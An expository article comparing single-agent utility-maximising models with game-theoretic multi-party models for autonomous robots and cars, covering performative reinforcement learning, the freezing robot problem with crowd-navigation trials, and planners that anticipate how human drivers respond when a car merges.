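# Single-agent utility maximisation and multi-party agent models for deployed autonomous systems

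## The textbook agent, and what changes when other parties act too

Artificial intelligence textbooks describe an intelligent system as an agent that observes its surroundings and acts to reach the outcomes that score highest on a fixed scale. The agent is the only decision-maker, and everything else, including other people, is part of its environment. Most planning and learning methods for robots and self-driving cars start from this single-agent model. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, uses a multi-party model instead, in which two or more parties make choices and each has its own aims. The difference hardly matters for a program that solves crosswords. But a self-driving car moves among drivers and pedestrians who watch it and adjust to it, and it serves both a passenger and a company on roads that neither owns. Its engineers therefore have to decide which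 model to build on.

### One agent and its environment

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For a person these include eyes and hands, and for a self-driving car, cameras and brakes. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. In principle one could write this rule as a table with a row for every possible history of observations, but an hour of driving would require far more rows than there are atoms in the universe, so real systems compute the action instead.

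To compare policies one needs a score. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better. An agent seldom knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the rule is to choose the action $a^*$ for which it is highest:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o),\qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}EU(a)$$

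Here $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces expected utility to Daniel Bernoulli's work on gambling in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944, when they proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, such as never ranking options in a circle, behaves as if maximising expected utility.

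Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated taxi on a busy road can leave a long or short gap behind the car ahead. A long gap gives a smooth ride, worth 10, unless another driver cuts in, which reduces the value to 0. Nobody can cut into a short gap, but the ride is less smooth and worth 7. If recordings of ordinary traffic show drivers cutting into one long gap in ten, the long gap has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. This is higher than 7, so the taxi should leave the long gap.

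Driving is a long run of such choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states, where a state $s$ is a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each step;
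- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The agent looks for the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$. This is expected utility again, with the utility of a whole trip written as the discounted sum of the rewards at each step. Reinforcement learning methods find such a policy by trial and error, usually without knowing $T$ beforehand.

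A car never has the full state. It cannot see round a lorry or into another driver's head. The partially observed version of the process therefore adds a probability $O(o\mid a,s')$ for each observation $o$ that the agent might receive. The agent keeps a belief $b(s)$, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each step:

$$b'(s')\propto O(o\mid a,s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

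For instance, the car treats whether the driver behind is in a hurry as a hidden part of the state, and estimates it from how closely that driver follows.

Other people enter both versions through $T$. Let $\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$ be the probability that driver $j$ does $a_j$ (brakes, say) in state $s$. The transition function that the car faces is then an average over everything that the others might do:

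$$T_{\text{car}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a_{\text{others}}}T(s'\mid s,a,a_{\text{others}})\prod_{j}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$$

The left-hand side looks like any other transition function, so the model represents a driver who brakes one time in ten the same way as a road that is icy one day in ten.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game keeps the parties apart. It has a set of players, a set of actions for each player and a utility function for each player, and everyone's utility depends on what all of them do. Write $U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$ for the expected utility of player $i$ when $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. A best response is a policy that makes this number as high as possible while the others keep to theirs. In an equilibrium every player's policy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by departing alone:

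$$U_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\le U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'$$

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-round game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. A game can have several equilibria, though, and an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. Herrmann and Abel (2025) illustrate both points with small games in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In one, two players each pick A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and nothing if they don't. Both picking A is an equilibrium, and so is both picking B. Two cars that reach a junction together face a similar problem in settling which goes first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 5. Mutual defection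 is the only equilibrium, though both players would do better if both cooperated. A single agent in a fixed environment has neither problem. Several policies may tie for the highest expected utility, but the agent does equally well with any of them.

The two models are closely related. Adding states and transitions to a game gives a stochastic game, and a Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one player. If all players but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, and the optimal policy in it is a best response to the others' policies. An engineer who treats other drivers as part of the environment is therefore computing a best response to how they drove when the data was recorded.

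Alternatively, a single agent could choose for everybody. In Herrmann and Abel's example, three robots with six actions each have 6³ = 216 joint actions, and each additional robot multiplies that number by six. In traffic, I expect this growth to be a smaller problem than the fact that nobody commands all the drivers on a road and the drivers do not share a utility function.

### When the transition probabilities stay fixed

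The averaging above works only if the $\pi_j$ stay fixed when the car's own policy changes. Other people may still react to what the car does. If drivers brake when the car indicates, the indicator light is part of the state and $T$ includes their reaction. The averaging fails when the others' habits depend on the car's policy, that is, on what the car would do in situations that have not yet come up. Martin (2026), in lecture slides on reinforcement learning, calls it the "naive idea" to let each agent learn as though the others were part of the environment, on the grounds that $T$ is not constant when it depends on their actions. That is slightly too strong, because $T$ stays constant when it averages over fixed habits.

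The taxi's gap shows how this happens. The one-in-ten rate came from ordinary traffic. Suppose drivers learn to recognise the taxis, notice that they always leave a long gap, and start cutting in four times in ten. The long gap is now worth 6 and the short gap 7, so the short gap is better. But if all the taxis switch to short gaps, drivers lose the habit, the rate falls back to one in ten, and the long gap looks better again. An engineer who collects new data after each switch and optimises as if drivers' behaviour were fixed will alternate between the two gaps indefinitely.

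Randomising helps. Let $q$ be the share of the time that the taxis leave a long gap, and let the cut-in rate rise in a straight line with it, as $0.1+0.3q$. The taxis' expected utility is then

$$V(q)=10q(0.9-0.3q)+7(1-q)=7+2q-3q^2$$

| Share of long gaps | Cut-in rate | Worth of a long gap | Worth of a short gap | Taxis' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 1/3 | 0.2 | 8 | 7 | 7.33 |
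| 2/3 | 0.3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

When the share is two thirds, the two gaps are worth the same, so the engineer sees nothing to improve. The best share is one third, but at that share the long gap looks better in the data. An engineer who took the cut-in rate as given would therefore abandon the best policy.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, set up a general framework for such cases, in which the deployed policy alters transitions and rewards. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the notation $M(\pi)=(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P^\pi,r^\pi,\rho,\gamma)$, where $\rho$ is the starting distribution. This differs from the textbook process only in that the transitions $P$ and rewards $r$ depend on the policy $\pi$. A performatively stable policy, like the share of two thirds, is the best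 one for the environment it produces. A policy is performatively optimal if it gives the best result after the environment has responded to it, as the share of one third does. Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated optimisation, with a smoothing term added to the objective, converges to a stable policy under certain assumptions about the transitions. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the environment adjust gradually, which suits drivers, whose habits take time to change. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work on performative reinforcement learning had aimed only at stable policies, and most reinforcement learning ignores the effect of deployment.

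People can also respond to a policy they predict but have not experienced. Bell and colleagues studied this case in 2021 as "Newcomb-like decision processes", named after a puzzle in which a predictor sets the pay-offs according to its forecast of the chooser's decision. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises their result. Learners that estimate the value of each action can converge only to "ratifiable" policies, which still look best once they are in force, and so may miss the optimal policy. The share of one third is not ratifiable.

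The single-agent model can be extended to account for drivers' habits by including the cut-in rate in the state and letting $T$ describe how it changes with the taxis' conduct. A far-sighted agent would then leave fewer long gaps because it would foresee the habit forming. Where people know the policy in advance, the agent can maximise over whole policies instead of single actions, like the leader in a game, who commits first while the others respond. Both extensions are sound, but they require a model of how other people form expectations about the car, and traffic data recorded before the car arrived contains little evidence about that. Whether an extension is worthwhile depends on how strongly people respond. If the cut-in rate had risen only to two in ten, the long gap would have been the right choice throughout, and the plain single-agent calculation would have found it.

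### What the textbooks say about taxis

Russell and Norvig's standard example of a task is driving an automated taxi. The taxi's performance measure, the textbook's term for the yardstick of success, includes reaching the right destination, saving fuel and time, reducing wear, obeying traffic law, disturbing other drivers little, keeping passengers safe and comfortable, and making a profit. They note that some of these goals conflict. The environment contains other traffic, pedestrians and customers, so other people are both part of what the taxi must navigate and people whose convenience counts towards its success.

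Russell and Norvig then ask whether the taxi must treat another vehicle as an agent or may treat it as an object that obeys physical laws, like a leaf in the wind. They count the other vehicle as an agent if its behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. By that test, taxi driving is a multi-agent environment. It is partly cooperative, because everyone gains from avoiding collisions, and partly competitive, because only one car fits into a parking space. They add that design problems in multi-agent environments often differ greatly from those with one agent. For example, it can be rational to communicate, or to act at random to avoid being predictable.

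David Poole and Alan Mackworth draw a sharper line in *Multiagent Framework*, a section of their textbook on computational agents. They define nature as a special agent that has no preferences and does not act strategically, and they include every non-strategic agent in it. They exclude other strategic agents, which decide on the basis of their own goals, and say an agent should be open to coordinating, cooperating and perhaps negotiating with them. Russell and Norvig's test is more permissive because it depends only on which description works best, so it may be enough to treat a distant car on a motorway like a leaf in the wind.

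Engineers at the British self-driving company Five report the same mismatch between the task and the usual way of modelling it. In *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) call driving intrinsically multi-agent, although engineers often focus on the one vehicle they control. One of their examples is the UK Highway Code rule against pulling out in a way that makes another driver slow down. A car cannot check that it complies without some model of what the other driver will do.

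### The standard model and its three assumptions

In the fourth edition of their book, in a section called *What Is AI?*, Russell and Norvig describe what they call the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine chooses the actions that best achieve it. Control theorists minimise a cost, statisticians minimise a loss and economists maximise utility in the same way. Russell and Norvig think the model is probably wrong in the long run because it assumes a fully specified objective. A car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, so someone must decide how much risk a faster trip justifies and how much the car may annoy other drivers. Russell's replacement makes the machine uncertain about what people want. That addresses the objective, but the problem with the taxi's gap would arise even if the objective were perfect.

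Engineers who apply the single-agent model usually make three assumptions, which can fail separately. One is that other parties do not respond to the agent's policy.

Another assumption is that the objective has one owner. The taxi's performance measure combines the interests of its principals, the passenger and the company it acts for, with those of third parties such as other drivers. Someone must weight these interests to produce a single number, and the people involved would choose different weights. Naudé observes that the basic rule of expected utility implicitly leaves out costs to others. He corrects it to $\arg\max_L \mathbb{E}[U(L)-C(L)]$, where $L$ is the option chosen and $C(L)$ its external cost, and calls the problem formidable. Defenders of utility theory can reply that a utility function can include anyone's interests, but someone must still decide how to weigh a minute of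 a passenger's time against a cyclist's fright, because the formula does not specify this.

The model also assumes that the agent has a clear boundary and an unchanging policy. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, and note that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent without learning much about it. For a robotaxi, the choice of boundary determines whether a software update counts as an outside event or as one of the agent's own actions. It is an outside event if the agent is one car, but an action if the agent is the company, in which case the current policy is only the latest version. In the example of the gap, a lone taxi would hardly have changed anyone's habits, but a fleet running the same program did, and the engineer who kept retraining the program was part of that process.

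A game drops only the single-agent model's assumption that others do not respond. Each player still has one utility function, and the set of players is given as part of the game's definition.

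## A robot crossing a crowded room

A planner that leaves out people's responses to a robot can fail even when a single robot meets strangers once, before they can have formed habits around it. The usual planner predicts where each person will walk, then searches for a path that stays clear of all the predictions. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described how this leads to the freezing robot problem. Once the room is complicated enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour, even though a workable path usually exists.

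### Why the robot stops

Suppose the robot's cameras measure a walker's sideways speed to within 0.2 metres per second. One second ahead, the walker's position is uncertain by 0.2 m to either side. Five seconds ahead it is uncertain by a metre, even if the walker never turns or changes pace. For two people walking 2 m apart, those margins meet in the middle and the gap between them disappears from the robot's map. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for such predictions, describes this growth with a covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, which records the spread of likely errors in position and velocity:

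$$\Sigma_{t+1}=A\Sigma_tA^{\top}+FWF^{\top}$$

Here $A$ moves the walker forward at constant velocity, $W$ is the variance of random accelerations, and $F$ converts those accelerations into changes of position and velocity. Each prediction step adds the second term again, with no new measurement to reduce the total.

Many engineers therefore tried to predict each walker more precisely. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis, argues that even perfect prediction of this kind would not be enough. Write $f^{(R)}$ for the robot's path, $f^{(1)},\dots,f^{(n)}$ for the walkers' paths and $z_{1:t}$ for everything observed so far. Let the cost $c$ be the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The planner picks the path with the lowest expected cost:

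$$J(f^{(R)})=\int c(f^{(R)},f^{(1)},\dots,f^{(n)})\,p(f^{(1)},\dots,f^{(n)}\mid z_{1:t})\,df$$

If the planner has the walkers' exact paths, the integral reduces to scoring the robot's route between fixed lines. Each additional walker leaves less free floor, so in a room of fixed size the best remaining path gets worse. Just two people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot to go around them, even if they would have stepped apart to let it through.

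The robot's path does not appear in $p$, so the predicted walkers move the same way whatever the robot does, and the "perfect" prediction is accurate only for people who ignore the robot. Real walkers adjust to one another and open gaps that were not there when they set out. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the planner has treated each walker as an object, like a leaf in the wind, rather than as another agent.

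Tests on a real robot also suggest that more accurate predictions alone do little to improve navigation. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) put a learned motion predictor into the controller of a self-balancing robot and had people walk around it in various ways in a laboratory. The predictor's accuracy carried over from recorded data to the laboratory, but the robot was no safer or faster than when its controller assumed that everyone would keep moving at their current velocity. Poddar and colleagues conclude only that the predictors may need to improve substantially, and the result does not prove that a lack of cooperation was the problem.

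### Predicting everyone together

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the robot and the walkers jointly. The planner starts with a separate probability distribution over whole paths for each party, the robot included. These distributions are Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to smooth curves and can be fitted to recorded tracks. The robot's destination enters as if it were a measurement of its final position. The planner then multiplies the distributions together and includes an interaction term $\psi$, which is small for any set of paths that brings two parties close together at the same moment:

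$$p(f^{(R)},f\mid z_{1:t})=\frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f^{(R)},f)\prod_{i=R}^{n}p(f^{(i)}\mid z^{(i)}_{1:t})$$

$$\psi(f^{(R)},f)=\prod_{i=R}^{n}\ \prod_{j=i+1}^{n}\ \prod_{\tau=t}^{T}\left(1-\alpha\,e^{-|f^{(i)}(\tau)-f^{(j)}(\tau)|^2/2h^2}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and the products run over the robot and all $n$ walkers. The safety margin $h$ comes from how closely real pedestrians pass each other, and $\alpha$, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly the term discourages crowding. (Trautman prints the distance without the square in the formula but squares it in the graph of the same function. The squared form is used here.)

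To evaluate the formula, the planner independently samples a path for each party and weights each complete set of paths by $\psi$. It looks for the most likely set and moves the robot one step along its path in that set. Then it takes new observations and repeats the calculation, about ten times a second in the experiments described below.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Two people walk towards the robot, drifting together as they talk. The example covers only the moment they reach it, when they will be 0.8 m apart and the robot's straight path will run midway between them. The standard deviation of sideways position is 0.3 m for each walker and 0.6 m for the robot, and the example uses $h=0.5$ m and $\alpha=0.99$. The table compares three joint outcomes. Its second column gives the probability of the walkers' and robot's positions under the separate predictions,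 relative to the most likely positions.

| Joint outcome | Separate predictions | Interaction term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes straight, walkers keep drifting together | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Robot goes straight, each walker steps 0.3 m aside | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Robot swings 1.1 m to one side, walkers keep drifting together | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

A planner that treats the walkers' paths as fixed can choose only between the first and third rows, and it chooses the detour. The joint planner also considers the second row, gives it the highest probability, and sends the robot straight ahead.

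Taking the negative logarithm of the formula turns the products into sums, so the most likely joint path minimises everybody's departures from their expected paths, plus a penalty for crowding. The planner uses this single objective to choose paths for the whole crowd, although it controls only the robot. The model is multi-party because the walkers' paths depend on the robot's, but it is not a game, because nobody has a separate utility function or computes a best response. The model also doesn't determine which of two equally good solutions people will choose. When a robot and a walker meet head on, passing on the left and passing on the right can be equally likely, and the robot and the walker may choose differently. *Winding Through* (2021) attributes both freezing and the "reciprocal dance", in which two parties keep stepping the same way, to models that leave out cooperation.

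### Trials in a university cafeteria

Trautman first tried the method on video of pedestrians at a doorway in Zurich, giving the planner the start and destination of someone who had walked through the crowd. Over ten cases, the joint planner's paths were 370 pixels long on average, against 378 for the real pedestrians and 403 for a planner that predicted each person separately. The crowd in the video had already made room for a person, so this tested only whether the planner could predict the opening, not whether people would make room for a robot.

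*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports a test in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m through the lunchtime crowd between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Between five and thirty people were usually present. At the busiest times there was about one person per square metre, which in that room meant people stood shoulder to shoulder. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Over about three months the team attempted around 800 runs and collected 488.

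They compared five kinds of control. Two planners used the joint model, one assuming a single known destination for each person and the other allowing for several, such as the pizza counter followed by the till. The non-cooperative planner also allowed for several destinations, using the same model, but predicted each person separately. A reactive planner moved straight ahead at whatever speed it rated safe. For the fifth kind, six people took turns driving the robot by remote control. Trautman followed the robot on every run and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and neither side was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Any run he had to stop counted as unsafe.

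| Control | Runs | Unsafe | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model, several destinations | 108 | 19% | Near that of human operators at most densities |
| Joint model, one destination | 89 | 28% | Little different from the version above |
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | Respectable when it finished |
| Reactive | 80 | None, by design | No progress above 0.55 people per square metre |
| Human operator | 85 | None, by definition | Best at every density |

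The second and third rows give the most informative comparison. The single-destination joint planner had the cruder model of where individuals were going, but it was unsafe less than half as often as the non-cooperative planner. This supports the claim that modelling people's responses matters more than refining the forecast of each person. The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in more than half its runs at crowd densities of 0.3 people per square metre and above, while the joint planner with several destinations was unsafe in fewer than 30% of its runs at densities up to 0.65.

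The room and the robot account for some of that difference. The non-cooperative planner rarely found a way through the middle, so it routed the robot along the walls, where the robot's steering was not precise enough to be safe. In a wider hall, the same planner might have taken long detours and made fewer emergency stops. Its respectable travel times also overstate its performance, because it finished mainly when the crowd happened to leave an opening.

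At densities near one person per square metre, the joint planner was comparable with human operators in the time taken by completed runs but not in safety, though Trautman and colleagues write that it performed comparably. In the two densest groups of runs, Trautman had to stop all five runs of the planner with several destinations and 15 of 16 runs of the non-cooperative one. He also knew which planner was running, and his presence a few metres behind the robot probably affected how people moved. He tried to behave the same way on every run, which limits the bias between planners, but the results still do not show how the crowd would have treated a robot on its own.

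People also had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. An earlier version, with a laptop and a camera on a pole, was nearly invisible to diners once the density passed 0.3 people per square metre. The team therefore enlarged the robot to roughly the size of a human torso.

### When people do not make room

A simpler remedy than Trautman's is to predict how people will react to each path the robot might take, $p(f\mid z_{1:t},f^{(R)})$, and then choose the path that suits the robot best. This is a single-agent model with people's reactions written into the environment. Trautman rejects it because it assumes the robot can fully control the crowd, which would produce an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous machine. A robot that counts on people to step aside may push them, or hit someone who stays put. In the example above, such a planner would ignore the factor of 0.37, which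 reflects how unlikely the walkers are to step aside, so going straight would look attractive however far they had to move.

This fault seems fixable without abandoning the single-agent model. An accurate model of reactions would include people who do not yield, and the cost function could penalise the robot for every step it makes others take. The joint model has the practical advantage of already including this penalty, because any large departure from a walker's expected path lowers the joint probability.

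Trautman replies that when people do not yield, observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation. Suppose the two walkers keep drifting together as the robot approaches, and the standard deviation of their predicted positions shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 m. The product for the second row then drops from 0.14 to about 0.00005, and the detour becomes the best choice. Trautman reports that the robot steered round people who did not yield in the cafeteria.

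But this takes time, which the cafeteria robot had because its top speed was 0.3 m per second and it could stop in about half a second. A separate rule cut its forward speed to zero when a collision was imminent but let it keep turning to look for a way out, so its safety did not depend on the joint model alone. Even so, Trautman had to stop about one run in five.

### Planners that learn from simulated crowds

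Many newer planners learn by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), and in principle they could discover that people make room. However, *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, reports that such planners often still freeze or move too cautiously in crowds. One remedy it describes is to predict where pedestrians are about to surround the robot and steer it away beforehand. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) combined this idea with a learned planner and reported over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenes. This remedy does not help a robot whose only route leads through the crowd.

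*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026), the most direct recent test, suggests that a learned planner can avoid freezing even in very dense simulated crowds. Its robot trained in a simulated 3 by 3 m square with 11 to 16 pedestrians and was tested with up to 21, or 2.3 people per square metre. Most of the earlier learned planners the paper lists had faced at most 0.4. At the highest density, the robot reached its goal without touching anyone in 86% of episodes, and it stood still for less than 1% of the time in every test. ORCA, a geometric method that assumes each party does its share of the avoiding, succeeded in 75% of episodes and froze more as the crowd thickened, even though it received everyone's true position and velocity. Assuming cooperation is therefore not enough to prevent freezing. Two earlier learned planners succeeded in only 12% and 10% of episodes; they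 collided often and also froze more.

Zhang and colleagues' planner is formally a single-agent one, since they describe the task as a partially observed Markov decision process and treat the crowd as a black box that produces the next state. The planner avoided freezing without an explicit joint prediction, which is evidence for the textbook model. However, the simulated pedestrians followed a fixed rule, which is the condition under which treating them as part of the environment works. The training reward also reduces the penalty for being close to people as the area around the robot fills up. This keeps the robot moving, but real people might experience it as pushing. In nearly all of its failures at the highest density, the robot reached the goal but touched someone on the way.

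Whether a planner can learn cooperation in a simulator depends on how the designers program the simulated people. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a version of CrowdNav++, a common benchmark, in which 20 simulated people avoid one another but do not react to the robot. This prevents a planner from scoring well by driving aggressively and relying on people to move aside, but the planner also trains among the same unresponsive walkers that cause freezing in Trautman's argument.

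Trials with real people are more encouraging, though small. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) crossed part of a busy science museum 20 times, often with about ten people nearby, and its developers observed no freezing or collisions. It moved only while a human supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have made room for the supervisor. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes trials of a learned planner at an outdoor gym, where people often blocked the robot's path and the robot turned aside to let them pass.

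## A car merging into traffic

The cafeteria robot could edge towards a gap and see whether people made room, because its top speed was 0.3 metres per second. A car on a motorway travels about a hundred times faster, so its planner has to predict how other drivers will respond. That prediction matters most when the car needs a gap that will open only if somebody in the next lane slows down.

Suppose an automated car in the right-hand lane has to move left, and a human driver in the left-hand lane is slightly behind it. The numbers here are invented. If she slows down and the car merges ahead of her, the car saves 2 seconds and she loses 3, because she has to regain her speed. If the car merges and she holds her speed, both have to brake or swerve to avoid a crash, which we count as a loss of 20 seconds each. If she slows down and the car stays in its lane, she loses 1 second.

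| | Driver makes room | Driver holds her speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | Car +2, driver −3 | Car −20, driver −20 |
| Car waits | Car 0, driver −1 | Car 0, driver 0 |

The planner chooses the row and the driver chooses the column. Which row the planner should choose depends on how it models her.

### The driver as a moving obstacle

The usual planner predicts from the driver's present motion that she will hold her speed. It therefore considers only the right-hand column, where merging is worth −20 and waiting is worth 0, so the car waits. In a busy lane, the planner makes the same prediction about the next driver, and the car may wait a long time. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes cars that never get to merge onto a highway for this reason. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues,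 2018) identifies this fault as the freezing robot problem.

Waiting is not always safe either. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson et al., 2019) cites an analysis of crashes involving automated cars in California. In 57% of them, a human driver had rear-ended the automated car. The paper attributes many of these crashes to the automated car doing something the driver behind did not expect.

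Applied correctly, the textbook formula for expected utility avoids this mistake because it uses the probability of an outcome given the agent's action. If $p$ is the probability that the driver makes room when the car merges, merging is worth $2p-20(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. A planner that fixes its forecast before considering its own move instead uses the probability that she slows down anyway, which is low because drivers seldom slow down when nobody is merging in front of them.

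### The driver as a follower

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the forecast depend on the car's plan. Let $u_R$ be a sequence of steering and speed commands for the car, $u_H$ the driver's sequence, $x^0$ the present situation, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ the total rewards of the car and the driver. The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

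$$u_H^*(x^0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x^0,u_R,u_H)$$

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\big(x^0,u_R,u_H^*(x^0,u_R)\big)$$

The first line finds the driver's best response to each plan the car might adopt. The second picks the plan that gives the car the highest reward once she has responded. The car is the leader in this game and the driver is the follower. If the car in the example merges, the driver's reward is −3 if she makes room and −20 if she doesn't, so she makes room. If the car waits, her reward is −1 if she makes room and 0 if she holds her speed, so she holds her speed. Given these responses, the car's reward is 2 for merging and 0 for waiting, so it merges. It carries out the first step of its plan, observes what she does and repeats the calculation.

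The planner needs the driver's reward function. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it beforehand with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded behaviour the rewards that would explain it. They wrote the reward $R_H$ as a weighted sum of features of the driving situation, assumed that people choose a path with probability proportional to $\exp(R_H)$, and looked for the weights that made the recorded driving most probable.

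In one comparison on a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treated the driver as an obstacle merged behind her, while a car using the nested calculation merged ahead and relied on her to brake. The method also produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed, such as blocking two lanes to make a driver move into a third.

Sadigh and colleagues then had people drive against the planner in a driving simulator. The results suggested that the car could change people's driving in the ways it planned. According to Dragan, a co-author, the car earned significantly more reward than it did when its planner treated people as obstacles. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, also reports greater efficiency than with the obstacle model. These comparisons measure the car's success by its own objective, so in the example,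 a merge that saves the car 2 seconds would count as a success even though the driver loses 3.

The follower model uses two reward functions but is still close to the single-agent model, because the planner maximises only $R_R$ and uses $R_H$ to predict how the environment will react. Including other people's reactions is enough to get the car out of its lane, which supports the defence that other people can be modelled as part of the environment.

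### What a follower cannot do

Fisac and colleagues object that the nested calculation requires the driver to observe or exactly predict the car's whole planned path, which is realistic only over very short periods. They also object that it assumes she takes that path as fixed and never tries to change it.

A real driver might see the car drifting towards the line and speed up to close the gap before it commits to merging. The car's best response would then be to wait, and the driver would lose no time, instead of 3 seconds. Both "car merges, driver makes room" and "car waits, driver holds her speed" are equilibria in this example. The follower model always produces the first, because in it the car commits before the driver does.

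Fisac and colleagues' alternative allows influence in both directions. It has a strategic level, which looks 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps, and a tactical level, which plans the next half-second of steering and acceleration in detail. At each strategic step the driver sees the car's current action $a_A$ but not its later plan, and picks her own action $a_H$ with probability

$$P(a_H\mid s,a_A)\propto e^{\beta Q_H(s,a_A,a_H)}$$

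Here $s$ is the situation on the road, and $Q_H$ is the total reward she can expect from that action onwards, including the effects of the car's later responses. She may therefore speed up now to make the car give up its merge. $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the best action, from choosing at random when $\beta$ is 0 to almost always picking the best one when it is large.

The computer solves this game backwards. It works out the best actions for the last half-second, uses their values to find the best actions for the half-second before, and continues back to the present. The result is a number $V_A(s)$ for every situation, which estimates how well the car can expect to do from there. The tactical level adds that number to its own short calculation over $M$ steps:

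$$\max_{u_A}\left[V_A(s_M)+\sum_{t=0}^{M}r_A(t)\right]$$

$r_A(t)$ is the car's reward at step $t$, and $s_M$ is the situation after the last step, simplified so that the strategic level can handle it. The full description of the two vehicles has eight variables. In the simpler of two versions, the strategic level keeps only the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed and the automated car's sideways position. This gives a grid of about 74,000 situations, whose values the team computed beforehand and stored. The other version adds the human driver's sideways position, so that the strategic level can consider whether she will change lanes.

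They compared both versions with the tactical level alone on a simulated two-lane highway. The car was rewarded for being in the left lane, being ahead of the other driver, and driving slightly faster than she did.

| Starting position of the automated car | Tactical level alone | With strategic values |
|---|---|---|
| Right lane, ahead of the driver | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Right lane, behind the driver | Overtakes but stays in the right lane | Overtakes and merges ahead |
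| Same lane, behind the driver | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Overtakes and returns to the lane ahead |

Fisac and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as successful if the car ended up in front. In the overtaking test, the simpler version reached almost 40 metres per second, about 5 above its target speed. The other version first drove up close behind the driver to pressure her into changing lanes, and overtook on the other side if she did not. Fisac and colleagues call this tailgating, as many drivers would.

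The strategic level looks much further ahead than the tactical planner, so its longer horizon alone might explain the improvement. To test this, Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon from half a second to 2 seconds and started its search from several different trajectories, but it still failed to overtake. Behind a driver who kept to a slow, constant speed, it braked abruptly because at every step it predicted that she would accelerate out of its way. They conclude that the false assumption about what the driver knows causes the poor performance. That explains the abrupt braking but not the failure to overtake, which also occurred with a driver who did know the planner's plan. Overtaking may need a horizon longer than 2 seconds, which took too much computation to test.

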